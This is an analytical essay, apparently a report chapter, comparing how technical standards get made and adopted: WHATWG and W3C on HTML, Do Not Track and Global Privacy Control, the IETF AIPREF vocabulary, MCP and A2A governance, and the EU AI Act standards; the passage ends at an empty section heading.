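WHATWG made quick progress, while XHTML 2 remained unfinished. In October 2006 W3C announced that it would work with WHATWG on HTML, and in 2009 it closed its XHTML 2 group, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019). For a while both organisations published nearly identical specifications from one source document. But W3C wanted to finish a version called HTML5, while WHATWG wanted to keep fixing and extending the text, as Bocoup's *Web Platform Governance* explains. In 2011 WHATWG stopped numbering versions and began calling its text a "living standard".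 The two organisations split the editing in 2012, and their texts diverged.

In January 2016, WHATWG's editors called W3C's version of HTML a "fork" that the HTML community had "soundly ignored" (van Kesteren, 2016). They told developers that crucial bug fixes would go into WHATWG's text. The editors were not neutral, but W3C itself later described having two specifications as "generally harmful for the community".

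The two sides clashed openly in April 2018 over version 4.1 of the DOM, the interface that lets a program read and change a web page. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all opposed it. W3C had hundreds of other members, but the standard went no further, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. Four members would be far too few to block a standard in a vote, but they could block this one because a standard for browsers is of little use if the main browsers ignore it.

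On 28 May 2019, W3C and WHATWG signed a memorandum that made WHATWG the main developer of both HTML and the DOM (W3C, 2019). W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1. WHATWG publishes a snapshot of each text about every six months, and W3C agreed to consider endorsing these snapshots as its own standards. W3C now directs readers to WHATWG's text as the single current version of HTML.

### How WHATWG decides

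Under WHATWG policy, only a standard's editor, or a deputy the editor appoints, may change its text. Anyone can propose a change or raise an objection online, but a new feature needs support from at least two implementers, organisations that build browser engines (the software that turns a page's code into what people see).

WHATWG prefers implementers to say they would like to build a feature soon, rather than only that it seems reasonable. It also strongly recommends a prototype and an absence of strong objections from other implementers. Implementers who support a feature are not obliged to build it. Denicola (2019) told another contributor that two implementers must support a feature but need not have finished building it, which lets engineers work from a complete specification. In *Working mode*, Van Kesteren describes the requirements for tests and implementer support as the biggest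 change since 2004 and hopes they will keep people from reopening old decisions.

WHATWG therefore looks for likely adopters before it accepts a feature, not after it has published one.

WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) gives a steering group the "final say in all matters". Its four founding members, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, still run it. A company can join only if it develops and widely distributes one of the core browser engines and every existing member agrees. Opera helped found WHATWG but gave up its own engine in 2013, so it would not qualify.

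The steering group also needs unanimity to change WHATWG's principles or amend the agreement. It makes other decisions by consensus, which it can presume if nobody keeps up a substantive objection. Any member can demand a vote, and a proposal then needs a two-thirds majority. With four members that means three votes, so any two companies can block a decision and could deadlock the group. The editors settle most questions about the text before that point.

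### What the settlement gained and cost

Developers now have one text to follow, and editors can correct a mistake without waiting for the next numbered version. Nobody has measured how much faster this is, but the failure of XHTML 2 is evidence against the old arrangement.

Everyone who doesn't make a browser lost out. Publishers, web developers and disability groups can argue for a feature, but they cannot add it without support from two implementers, and they have no seat on the steering group.

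Under the 2019 memorandum between W3C and WHATWG, objections can go through W3C. A W3C working group first tries to resolve the matter with WHATWG's editors, then takes it to the steering group, and then looks for a solution outside the main text, such as a separate extension. W3C's technical advisers can give a non-binding opinion. If the objection remains, W3C's Director rules on it.

Even if the Director upholds the objection, WHATWG does not have to change anything. W3C can refuse to endorse the snapshot or publish a companion document. If negotiation fails, W3C can publish its own version of HTML, and WHATWG can then end the agreement. The threat to publish a separate version is weak because the browser makers had already shown that they could ignore W3C's version. Most of the memorandum is explicitly non-binding, and either side can leave with nine months' notice.

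Other W3C members probably lost less than this suggests, because even before 2019 they could not force browser makers to implement anything. They mainly lost an organisation willing to publish an alternative.

### A signal that websites could ignore

Do Not Track added a short line to the request a browser sends whenever it loads something from a website. "DNT: 1" meant the user preferred not to be tracked, and "DNT: 0" meant the user allowed it. Ten consumer groups had proposed something similar in 2007, modelled on the American list of people who don't want calls from telemarketers. Browsers began to include the signal in late 2010, and W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011.

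The group planned one document to define the signal and another to define what a website must do on receiving it. When W3C circulated a draft charter that July, Alissa Cooper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked whether anyone would have to follow these practices. W3C did not intend to enforce them. Schwartz (2011), in *W3C Proposes Do Not Track Privacy Standard*, expected advertising associations to hold their members to the standard, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against advertisers that falsely said they complied. Neither would have put much pressure on a company that had made no promises.

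The Do Not Track signal was easy to implement. Mozilla reportedly needed only 13 lines of code, and by 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But the group spent years arguing about what "tracking" meant.

Advertisers mostly took the signal to mean "do not target", or stop choosing ads based on a person's browsing. Consumer groups and regulators wanted it to mean "do not collect" as well, because stored data can leak or end up with a government. The industry replied that it needed detailed records to detect fraud, prove that ads had run and satisfy auditors. One representative said some records had to be kept for up to seven years.

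In June 2012, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla and Stanford participants proposed a compromise in which advertisers would target groups of at least 1,024 people without identifying anyone individually. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping the unique identifiers they stored in people's browsers.

### Browser defaults

Advertisers could tolerate the Do Not Track signal much more easily if few people sent it. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation programme, promised at a White House event to start work on honouring browser signals, and expected to finish within nine months. Its existing opt-out was inconvenient, and by April 2013 fewer than 2 million people had adopted it, in a country of more than 300 million.

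Microsoft then announced in May 2012 that its next browser would send the signal unless users turned it off. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not send the signal by default, but had no way to stop them. Antivirus programs, browser add-ons and network equipment could also send it, and a website could not tell whether the user had chosen to send it.

By July 2013 advertisers were receiving the signal from 20 to 25 percent of users, according to Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau. That was roughly 30 times the share of Americans who had used the DAA's opt-out. Zaneis said the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out but that this was "no longer tenable", and he expected the share to approach 50 percent soon. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for published evidence that the share was rising so fast. Even at 20 percent, the promise had become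 much more expensive to keep.

### The chairs' decision

In the summer of 2013 the working group had to choose between two drafts. Co-chair Peter Swire had prepared one in June with W3C staff. The DAA and other industry members submitted the other, which defined tracking so narrowly that companies could keep targeting ads at people who sent the Do Not Track signal. Under the industry draft, a company could record that "cookie ID 1234", its label for one browser, had an interest score of 14 for buying flowers, as long as it deleted the addresses of the pages the score was based on.

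| Text | What counts as tracking | Can an ad company keep a profile of someone who sends the signal and use it to target ads? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 draft | Keeping or using data linked to a user or device after the page has loaded | Not without the user's permission |
| Industry proposal, 2013 | Keeping or using a record of the sites or addresses a user visited across unrelated websites | Yes, if it deletes the addresses |
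| Final text, 2019 | Collecting data on a user's activity across different companies' sites and using, keeping or sharing it elsewhere | Not without the user's permission |

As a tiebreaker in such cases, the group's chairs could choose the option with the "least substantiated objections", according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016). They weighed members' reasons rather than counting votes. This gave them more power than an IETF chair has when a group is evenly split between two designs.

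Swire and the other co-chair, Matthias Schunter of Intel, received 27 formal comments and chose the June draft on 15 July. They gave their reasons in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). They did not think the industry proposal changed enough, because it would not have made the signal reduce either targeting or collection. They also refused to consider amendments that merely restated that proposal.

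Several members had warned that few companies would adopt the June draft. The chairs acknowledged that wide adoption might conflict with a significant change in practice, and pointed out that Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported the draft. But those three supported it as browser makers, which only had to send the signal, while the advertising companies that received it had to give up data and income.

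### Withdrawal and closure

The DAA left the working group on 17 September 2013. In a letter reproduced in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits 'Do Not Track' Group*, it complained that the group still had not defined tracking, accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures, and argued that W3C was suited to technical questions and not to public policy.

The complaints about procedure deserve some weight because they did not come only from the losing side. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate at Stanford who had opposed the industry proposal, wrote that the group lacked "clear rules of decision" and quit in July. On a call that month, Apple's David Singer asked which of three documents the group was working from (W3C, 2013). Alan Chapell, another participant, complained that the decision did not mention members who had objected to both drafts.

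Better procedure would probably not have been enough. Three of the DAA's member associations, including the Interactive Advertising Bureau, stayed in the group, which eventually agreed on a definition of tracking and published a full set of rules as a candidate standard in 2016. The final version, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), still allowed websites to use data about their own visitors. It also allowed outside companies to keep the data they needed for security, billing, fixing errors and limiting how often someone saw the same ad. A company could even ignore the signal and still meet the rules' disclosure provisions if it told the browser and explained why in its privacy policy.

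The group had resolved its main disagreement, but adoption did not follow. Its last charter, which began in January 2017, turned to European privacy law and listed endorsement by some EU regulators as a "stretch goal". W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. In *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, Fielding and Singer (2019) attribute the closure to insufficient deployment and the absence of plans to support the system. Wendy Seltzer of W3C wrote in an email about the closing statement that too few sites were willing to adopt the specification and that browser makers had stopped developing their implementations.

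### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal similar to Do Not Track. It tells websites not to sell a person's data or share it for certain kinds of advertising. The main difference is that businesses covered by California's privacy law must obey GPC.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires a business that sells or shares personal information to treat a recognised signal as a valid opt-out for that browser or device, and for any profile it has linked to them. The business cannot demand further information first. The signal overrides any earlier permission the person gave that business to sell the data, though the business may point out the conflict.

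The duty predates this proposal. California's Attorney General enforced it against the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, a case listed by the law firm Lowenstein (2026). The table adds later examples from the law firms Cooley (2026) and WilmerHale, and from *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) and *California Opt-Out Fines* (Digital Compliance Bureau).

| Date | Company | Payment | What regulators alleged |
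|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Did not process GPC signals or disclose that it sold data |
| Early 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Did not properly treat GPC signals as opt-outs |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals, among other failings |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Did not honour opt-outs, though not necessarily GPC signals |
| November 2026 | Filson | $218,000 | The same |

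In September 2025, the attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut joined California's in announcing an investigation of GPC compliance (Goodwin, *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight*, 2025). The Polaris investigation led to Minnesota's first case under its privacy law. California's two privacy enforcers imposed more than $4.22 million in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). On 4 December 2026, the state's privacy agency opened a formal comment period on its proposed signal rules (CalPrivacy, 2026). From January 2027, a separate California law will require browsers to offer such a signal.

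These cases show that ignoring GPC can cost a company money, but they do not show how many companies obey it. Regulators publicise violations, so companies that comply do not appear in the record. The penalties are small for a company like Disney, and large companies were still breaking the rules four years after the Sephora case.

GPC is also an imperfect test of what enforcement alone would have done for Do Not Track. It restricts businesses less, because they can still collect data for their own use. California also decided what the signal means, in addition to enforcing it. In the Sephora case, the Attorney General treated giving data to outside companies for analytics and advertising as a "sale", which settled the kind of question that W3C's group had argued about for years.

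### Who decides and who pays

Someone had to choose a single text for the HTML standard, and browser makers already had good reason to follow a common one, since people blame the browser when a page doesn't work. But it mattered who made the choice. W3C had chosen XHTML 2, and the browser makers declined to build it. WHATWG's decisions take effect largely because the companies that make them also implement them.

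That solution would have worked badly for Do Not Track. Rules written by the companies that had to comply would presumably have resembled the industry proposal. More companies might have adopted them, but people who sent the signal would still have seen targeted ads based on their browsing. The chairs refused to accept this outcome, but they could not make advertising companies follow the stricter draft. Each company would have given up income mainly to benefit other people, as in the earlier example of a safety standard.

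An earlier decision might have done more. The group's first charter ran only until July 2012. At that point the DAA had recently promised to honour browser signals, and far fewer people were sending them than later did. If the chairs had settled on a modest standard by then, some companies might have publicly committed to it, and the FTC could have pursued those that broke the commitment. Companies could still have withdrawn it after a quarter of their users began to opt out.

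## AI standards for web content and software agents

Since January 2025, an IETF working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) has been trying to define a signal, similar to Do Not Track, that websites could use to ask AI companies not to train models on a page or use it in other ways. The group planned to finish in August 2025 but was still arguing about definitions in November 2026.

Anthropic had a much easier time with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. It wrote the protocol itself, released it in November 2024, and within six months had the backing of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

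The obvious explanation for their different outcomes is that MCP, unlike AIPREF, had an owner. The two standards also differ in who gains from them. An AI company that adopts MCP can connect its models to more software, while one that obeys a publisher's refusal under AIPREF gives up material it could otherwise have used.

### What AIPREF is supposed to write

Websites already give instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in a file called robots.txt. Each rule names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. A publisher who wants to stay out of AI training has to find the name of each AI company's crawler and keep that list of names up to date.

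The group's IETF charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, calls for a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicts between them. It excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, and auditing of AI training. A finished standard would therefore let publishers state a preference clearly but would not help them check whether anyone had followed it. In the group's working draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) acknowledge that a company receiving a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

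The signal may still have some force in Europe. Alissa Cooper, who asked in 2011 whether anyone would have to follow Do Not Track, explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. Work on that code also helped prompt the IETF effort.

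The code raised the stakes inside the group, where some participants opposed broad categories because they feared that regulators would later make them compulsory. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) argues that this fear was overstated, because the relevant promise in the code covers only training. Open Future, a policy organisation, wrote the original proposal for the vocabulary, so it had an interest in calming such fears. Even if the fear was overstated, the participants behaved much as Fearon's model predicts, bargaining harder over rules they expected to become binding.

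### Training, use and search

If a website publishes a recipe, a company could train a model on the page, a chatbot could look it up while answering a question, or a search engine could list it. The September 2026 draft calls these uses "AI Training", "AI Use" and "Search". A site that wanted to allow only search would send "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y". If it left out a category, its preference for that category would count as unknown, and each company would decide what to assume.

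The main question about training is which models the definition should cover. Hardly any publishers object to a spam filter that has learned from their pages. But a company might train a model to sort text and later use it to write text, which some participants called a "bait-and-switch". In April 2026 a poll of meeting participants strongly favoured a broad definition covering AI models in general, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). IETF polls are not binding, however, and the August and September drafts cover only models that generate content.

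"Use" has caused the most trouble. Publishers want to be able to refuse it. At the April meeting, they presented data suggesting that chatbots' lookups were replacing visits from search engines and that small sites were losing heavily. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes", which a chatbot assembles from several sources and may attribute to one of them.

Their opponents reply that a general right to refuse AI would affect much more than chatbots. Screen readers, captioning tools and translation tools process web pages, increasingly with AI, and copyright law has traditionally left much of this processing outside a publisher's control. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access as a central benefit of an open internet. Open Future concluded after a meeting in July 2025 that the two positions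 were "irreconcilable".

The latest definition exempts pages that the user provides directly, in an attempt to narrow the dispute. The exemption covers someone who uploads an article and asks for a summary. The group has not decided whether it also covers someone who pastes in a link. If it does, a chatbot could fetch a page that its own crawler should have left alone.

Nearly everybody wanted sites to be able to refuse AI and still appear in search results, so search looked easier, but search engines use AI throughout. At a meeting in Zürich in autumn 2025, a search company confirmed that it needs to train models on the pages in its index to produce good results. A site that refused training but allowed search would therefore have given contradictory instructions. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) records that participants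 could not agree on a name for the category either, and temporarily called it "Lederhosen".

In the September 2026 draft, permission for search includes any training that search requires, as long as the company uses the resulting models only for search. That permission doesn't include writing summaries. But publishers must trust a search company to keep those models separate from its other models, because the charter excludes audits.

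The group also disagreed about whether to list good reasons for ignoring a preference. In 2025 the editors listed examples, such as a library preserving old websites or a person making captions. At the April meeting one participant wanted to keep such a list because cautious institutions might otherwise give up lawful activities. Others replied that the IETF had no mandate to grant exceptions. The current draft contains no list and leaves the matter to each recipient and the law.

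### How the 2025 agreement came apart

After meeting in Brussels in April 2025, the group seemed close to finishing. Participants wanted a simple framework with one broad category for all automated processing and narrower ones for training. A smaller team met in London that July and left thinking consensus was near, although it had rushed the discussion of "use".

The argument continued on the mailing list. On 8 August the chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, wrote that they found it "difficult to see a path to consensus" on "use" and told the editors to remove it for now. IETF chairs can do little more than that, and these two couldn't make publishers stop asking for the disputed text.

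In September the chairs issued a last call, the final request for objections. Several participants objected to the basis of the whole document. Their main point, as IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) summarises it, was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. On this view, refusing AI is a bit like refusing to let anyone process a page with the Python programming language. Publishers care more about what a company does with their work, such as replacing it with a summary, than about which tool it uses.

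The last call failed, and on 23 September the IETF moved both of the group's deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026. In the slides for the next meeting, the IETF's *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025), the chairs noted that many people had joined since Brussels and that the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent then. They asked whether the charter was still achievable.

An open group is especially vulnerable to having its agreements reopened. The Brussels participants could agree only for themselves, and anyone who learned of the work later could join and restart the debate. More people had reason to do so as the text neared publication. WHATWG avoids this problem by giving four companies the final say, but AIPREF would have lost much of its legitimacy if it had shut out publishers or disability advocates.

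In Zürich the participants started again, this time basing the categories on purposes and visible results. They proposed one category for making foundation models (large general-purpose models), another for AI output shown to users, and a third for search. By the November meetings in Montreal the group was "back to square one", according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which is AI-generated and not the official record. Participants disagreed about the catch-all category because it would cover uses that nobody had yet thought of, which supporters wanted and opponents disliked.

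By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the contentious terms and were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product". The table shows how the draft changed.

| Date | Training | Other AI uses | Search | Catch-all category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | All AI models, with a subcategory for generative ones | Any input to a trained model | Directing users to the source | Yes |
| September 2025 (failed last call) | The same | None | The same, excluding summaries | Yes |
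| October 2025 | Foundation models | Output shown to users | Links and word-for-word excerpts | Undecided |
| August 2026 | Generative models | None | Links and excerpts, including the training that search needs | None |
| September 2026 | Generative models | Input to a generative model, unless the user provides it directly | The same | None |

The category for other uses has been removed from the draft twice and restored both times. Removing it made the document easier to finish but less useful to publishers, who kept bringing it back. Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft includes a note warning readers that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The September draft repeats the warning, and the group missed its second deadline.

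By early November, Cooper judged that the group was close to settling a definition of training and had mostly agreed, provisionally, on search. "Use" remained contentious.

### Signals from outside the group

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, did not wait for the IETF. In September 2025 it published its own "content signals", with separate settings for search, AI input and AI training. It added them to the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had asked Cloudflare to manage those files. Cloudflare can also block crawlers before they reach a customer's site. This gives it some of the enforcement power that AIPREF's charter excludes, but only over crawlers it can identify.

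Really Simple Licensing (RSL) appeared the same month with support from companies including Reddit and Yahoo. It lets a site publish licence terms that software can read, such as a fee for each crawl or for each time an AI system uses a page in an answer. RSL could in principle turn the dispute over "use" into a negotiation over price, with the fee serving as the kind of side payment that helps in the war-of-attrition model. This would work only if AI companies were willing to pay or courts made them.

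These alternatives have not yet badly fragmented the field. Open Future pointed out that the categories that came out of Zürich broadly match Cloudflare's, and a participant at the April 2026 meeting said that RSL and content signals are both meant to be compatible with AIPREF. A site can publish several signals at once, but this will cause problems later if companies interpret them differently.

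Some publishers have turned to governments. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they asked leaders at an October summit to commit to monitoring how AI uses news. The campaign also won backing for SPUR, a separate telemetry standard. AIPREF is not allowed to work on monitoring.

The most important alternative came from the AI companies. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a short draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to support it by 2027. The draft uses the existing robots.txt grammar. A site writes an ordinary rule but replaces the crawler's name with a word for a purpose, such as AI training. Many existing crawlers can already read such rules, and publishers no longer have to keep a list of crawlers.

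The draft has no formal standing. Anyone can submit a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. Cooper thinks the lack of standing may hardly matter, because if enough sites adopt the rule, it will become the usual way to refuse training, whatever AIPREF decides.

However, the companies chose to cover training without offering an equivalent setting for search, although Google and Microsoft together hold almost the entire search market and could have offered one. The rule's meaning will also vary slightly between companies. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover "grounding", in which Gemini bases an answer on web pages it has looked up. Sites that rely on Microsoft's older opt-outs must switch to the new one by 1 March 2027 or lose them.

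The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Before the meeting, AIPREF's chairs had asked participants about another one in February 2027, so they evidently did not expect to finish. On 25 November, Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, told participants that the chairs would treat sustained arguments about competition law as disruptive because they "prevent us from making technical progress". The chairs did not announce an agreement on the vocabulary that day. They have a point about competition law, since they are not judges, but a joint announcement by four of the largest AI companies about how they will treat publishers was bound to raise questions about market power, and the group has no way to answer them.

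### How rivals came to adopt MCP

An AI assistant is more useful if it can read a calendar, search a company's files or update a database. Without a common protocol, each assistant needs a separate connector for each tool, so 10 assistants and 100 tools need 1,000 connectors. If they all support the same protocol, each needs only one implementation of it, or 110 in total.

Anthropic published MCP under an open licence, and rivals could adopt it easily. When OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, developers had already built many MCP connectors that OpenAI's products could then use. Each company that adopted the protocol made it more useful to the next.

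The maintainers published four versions between November 2024 and November 2025, correcting faults in the early ones. In March 2025 they replaced the original method of carrying messages over the web. In June, after security engineers criticised the earlier design, they reworked how tools check a user's permissions. A small team with final authority can correct mistakes quickly, but each correction made work for people who had built to the previous version.

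In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body. Its governing board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project still makes its own technical decisions.

The transfer changed who owns MCP more than who decides what goes into it. Under rules the project adopted earlier in 2025 and kept when it moved, anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer has to sponsor it. A group of core maintainers then accepts or rejects the proposal. Lead maintainers can veto the group's decisions and appoint or remove its members. The first two lead maintainers were the Anthropic engineers who created the protocol.

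A few named people make the final decision on disputed changes to MCP, and the rules expect them to explain their reasons in public. The licence allows a company that disagrees to publish its own version. That company would then lose access to connectors built for the original, so a threat to leave is believable only if several large companies would leave together.

### Agent2Agent and finding other agents

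Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. MCP connects a model to tools, while A2A lets AI agents from different companies pass work to each other.

IBM launched a competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March. In August it merged the design into A2A and joined A2A's technical steering committee, whose other members are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Each company has one of the eight seats, so Google can no longer settle a disputed change alone.

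The merger took five months from the launch of IBM's protocol. Unlike the ultrawideband camps, IBM had little to lose, because its protocol had few users and it got a share in running the replacement. The models predict quick agreement when vested interest is small. Google had also already given up control of its protocol, which helped because IBM might have been less willing to join one that a competitor still owned.

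The companies have yet to settle how an agent should find another agent that it has never dealt with. An A2A agent publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, at a standard address on its website, but that helps only those who already know the website. MCP's maintainers run a registry of connectors. By 2026 there were several competing proposals for something broader:

- The Agent Name Service, which the domain seller GoDaddy supports, gives agents names that resemble web addresses, with certificates to prove who runs them.
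- DNS-AID, from engineers at the network company Infoblox and elsewhere, would list agents in the domain name system that browsers already use to find websites.
- AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started, spreads a directory of agents across many computers.

Everybody gains if software agents can find each other, so agent discovery is mostly a compatibility problem. But whoever runs the main directory might charge for listings or favour its own customers, so companies have more to fight over than they do with a message format. GoDaddy and Infoblox both propose designs that build on what they already sell. The directories could coexist if software can read more than one.

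### Do owners explain the difference?

The table compares these cases with an earlier attempt by OpenAI to connect its chatbot to other companies' software.

| Standard | Who settles a dispute | What an AI company gives up by adopting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI | Little | OpenAI closed them in 2024 |
| MCP | Core and lead maintainers | Little | Main rivals adopted it |
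| A2A | Committee of eight companies | Little | Absorbed IBM's rival protocol |
| Kelley's training signal | In practice, the companies that support it | Training on pages whose owners refuse | Four companies plan to support it by 2027 |
| AIPREF | Chairs, who call rough consensus | Training and perhaps other uses | No agreed text |

Having a company behind a protocol does not ensure that it survives. OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 for much the same purpose as MCP, and Microsoft promised two months later to support the same format. OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024. Many other company protocols have presumably disappeared with less notice, so looking only at MCP overstates how often they succeed.

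The better evidence about stakes comes from within AIPREF. The same chairs applied the same rules to every category, yet the group came close to agreement on training and made no progress on "use". Several AI companies already let publishers refuse training in some way, so a shared signal would have required little more of them. A "use" category would restrict products that answer questions from web pages, and publishers blame these products for taking their readers. Money is only part of the explanation, because "use" is also harder to define, and many of its opponents were defending readers rather than AI companies.

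Kelley's signal comes closest to testing ownership where the stakes are high. A few companies agreed on a text and committed to it while AIPREF was still debating, so a small group can get past a deadlock over content preferences. But the companies included only what they were willing to concede. The advertising industry's proposal for Do Not Track had the same limitation, and W3C's chairs rejected it for that reason.

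Anthropic's ownership of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) probably helped the protocol. Anthropic could release a working version without first consulting its competitors, and the maintainers could settle details that a committee might have debated for months. These advantages mattered because competitors wanted to use the protocol.

A tiebreaker with the same powers could give AIPREF a finished vocabulary within weeks, but AI companies could ignore a category for "use" wherever no law or contract obliges them to follow it. Publishers who want more than the four companies have offered need an organization that can impose consequences on companies that refuse, such as a network operator that blocks crawlers, a court or a regulator.

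## Formal AI standards under the European AI Act

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the European Union's AI Act and set a deadline for them, and regulators can penalise companies that break the Act. AIPREF's publishers have no comparable backing. CEN and CENELEC still missed the original deadline and then an extended one. By late October 2026, only one of their standards had gained legal effect.

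### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act puts heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These makers must manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight, among other things. The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

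JTC 21, a joint CEN-CENELEC committee founded in 2021, drafts the AI standards. According to its secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), participants come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profit organisations. Officials from the Commission's AI Office attend the working groups and assess whether each draft would satisfy the request, but they do not write the text.

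A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national members vote and anyone in their countries can comment. National members normally vote again on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC then publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings a presumption of conformity only after that citation.

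A company can still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, so JTC 21 remains a voluntary body. But most companies will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard than build their own case, which makes non-adoption much less likely than it was for Do Not Track. The standard's legal effect also gives companies more reason to fight over its content, as Fearon's model predicts.

### Two missed deadlines

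The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so the drafters spent 14 months preparing for a law that could still change and then had nine months left. ISO and IEC allow 36 months for an ordinary project.

In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC admitted that its work on the AI Act standards was late and would probably finish in 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission revised its request for the standards in June. The secretariat's slides give the new deadline as August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. Even if the standards met that deadline, companies would have had no time to apply them before the rules took effect.

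The exception is EN 18286, the quality management standard, which covers how a company organises, checks and documents its work on high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 21 October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists no other harmonised standard under the Act and describes the rest as still in development. The table combines that update with a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

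| Subject | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

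JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July, but most are background reports or cover topics such as the skills of AI ethicists.

EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's request, only slightly longer than the 36 months ISO and IEC would have allowed. Part of the delay was therefore due to an optimistic deadline. The other standards are now well past 36 months, so the deadline cannot fully explain the delays.

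### The measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN-CENELEC's Technical Board, which oversees all its standards work, postponed new JTC 21 projects that the Commission had not requested. At a meeting on 14–16 October, it changed how the committee would draft and approve the late standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

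| Stage | Usual procedure | October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group agrees on the text | A small group of experts already active in the committee finishes six of the most delayed drafts |
| Working group's role | Decides when the draft is ready | Receives the draft for information and final comments |
| Comments from the enquiry | The committee deals with them before the final vote | If the draft passes, comments can wait for the next version |
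| Final vote by national members | Normally required | Skipped if the enquiry vote is positive |

The small drafting group could settle wording that a working group had argued over for months, but national members could still reject the result at the enquiry.

Leaders of several standards projects objected that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the departure from the usual process was "exceptional", MLex reported the same day. JTC 21's chair then worked with the project leaders on a plan to apply the measures while taking their concerns into account.

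The objectors' concern about the comments was reasonable. A member who finds a serious flaw during the enquiry normally expects the committee to deal with it before publication, but under the new procedure companies might have to follow the flawed text until a revision appears.

The results show little sign of acceleration. The quality management group agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October, the day the Technical Board's meeting began, so that agreement cannot be credited to the measures, although skipping the final vote may have saved time later. The committee planned to send its logging draft to enquiry on 23 January 2026, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition of the draft with a date of 1 July. Between those dates the committee also split the draft, which had covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, into three parts. The work might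 have been even slower without the small group, but there is no comparable committee to test this against.

### Postponing the law

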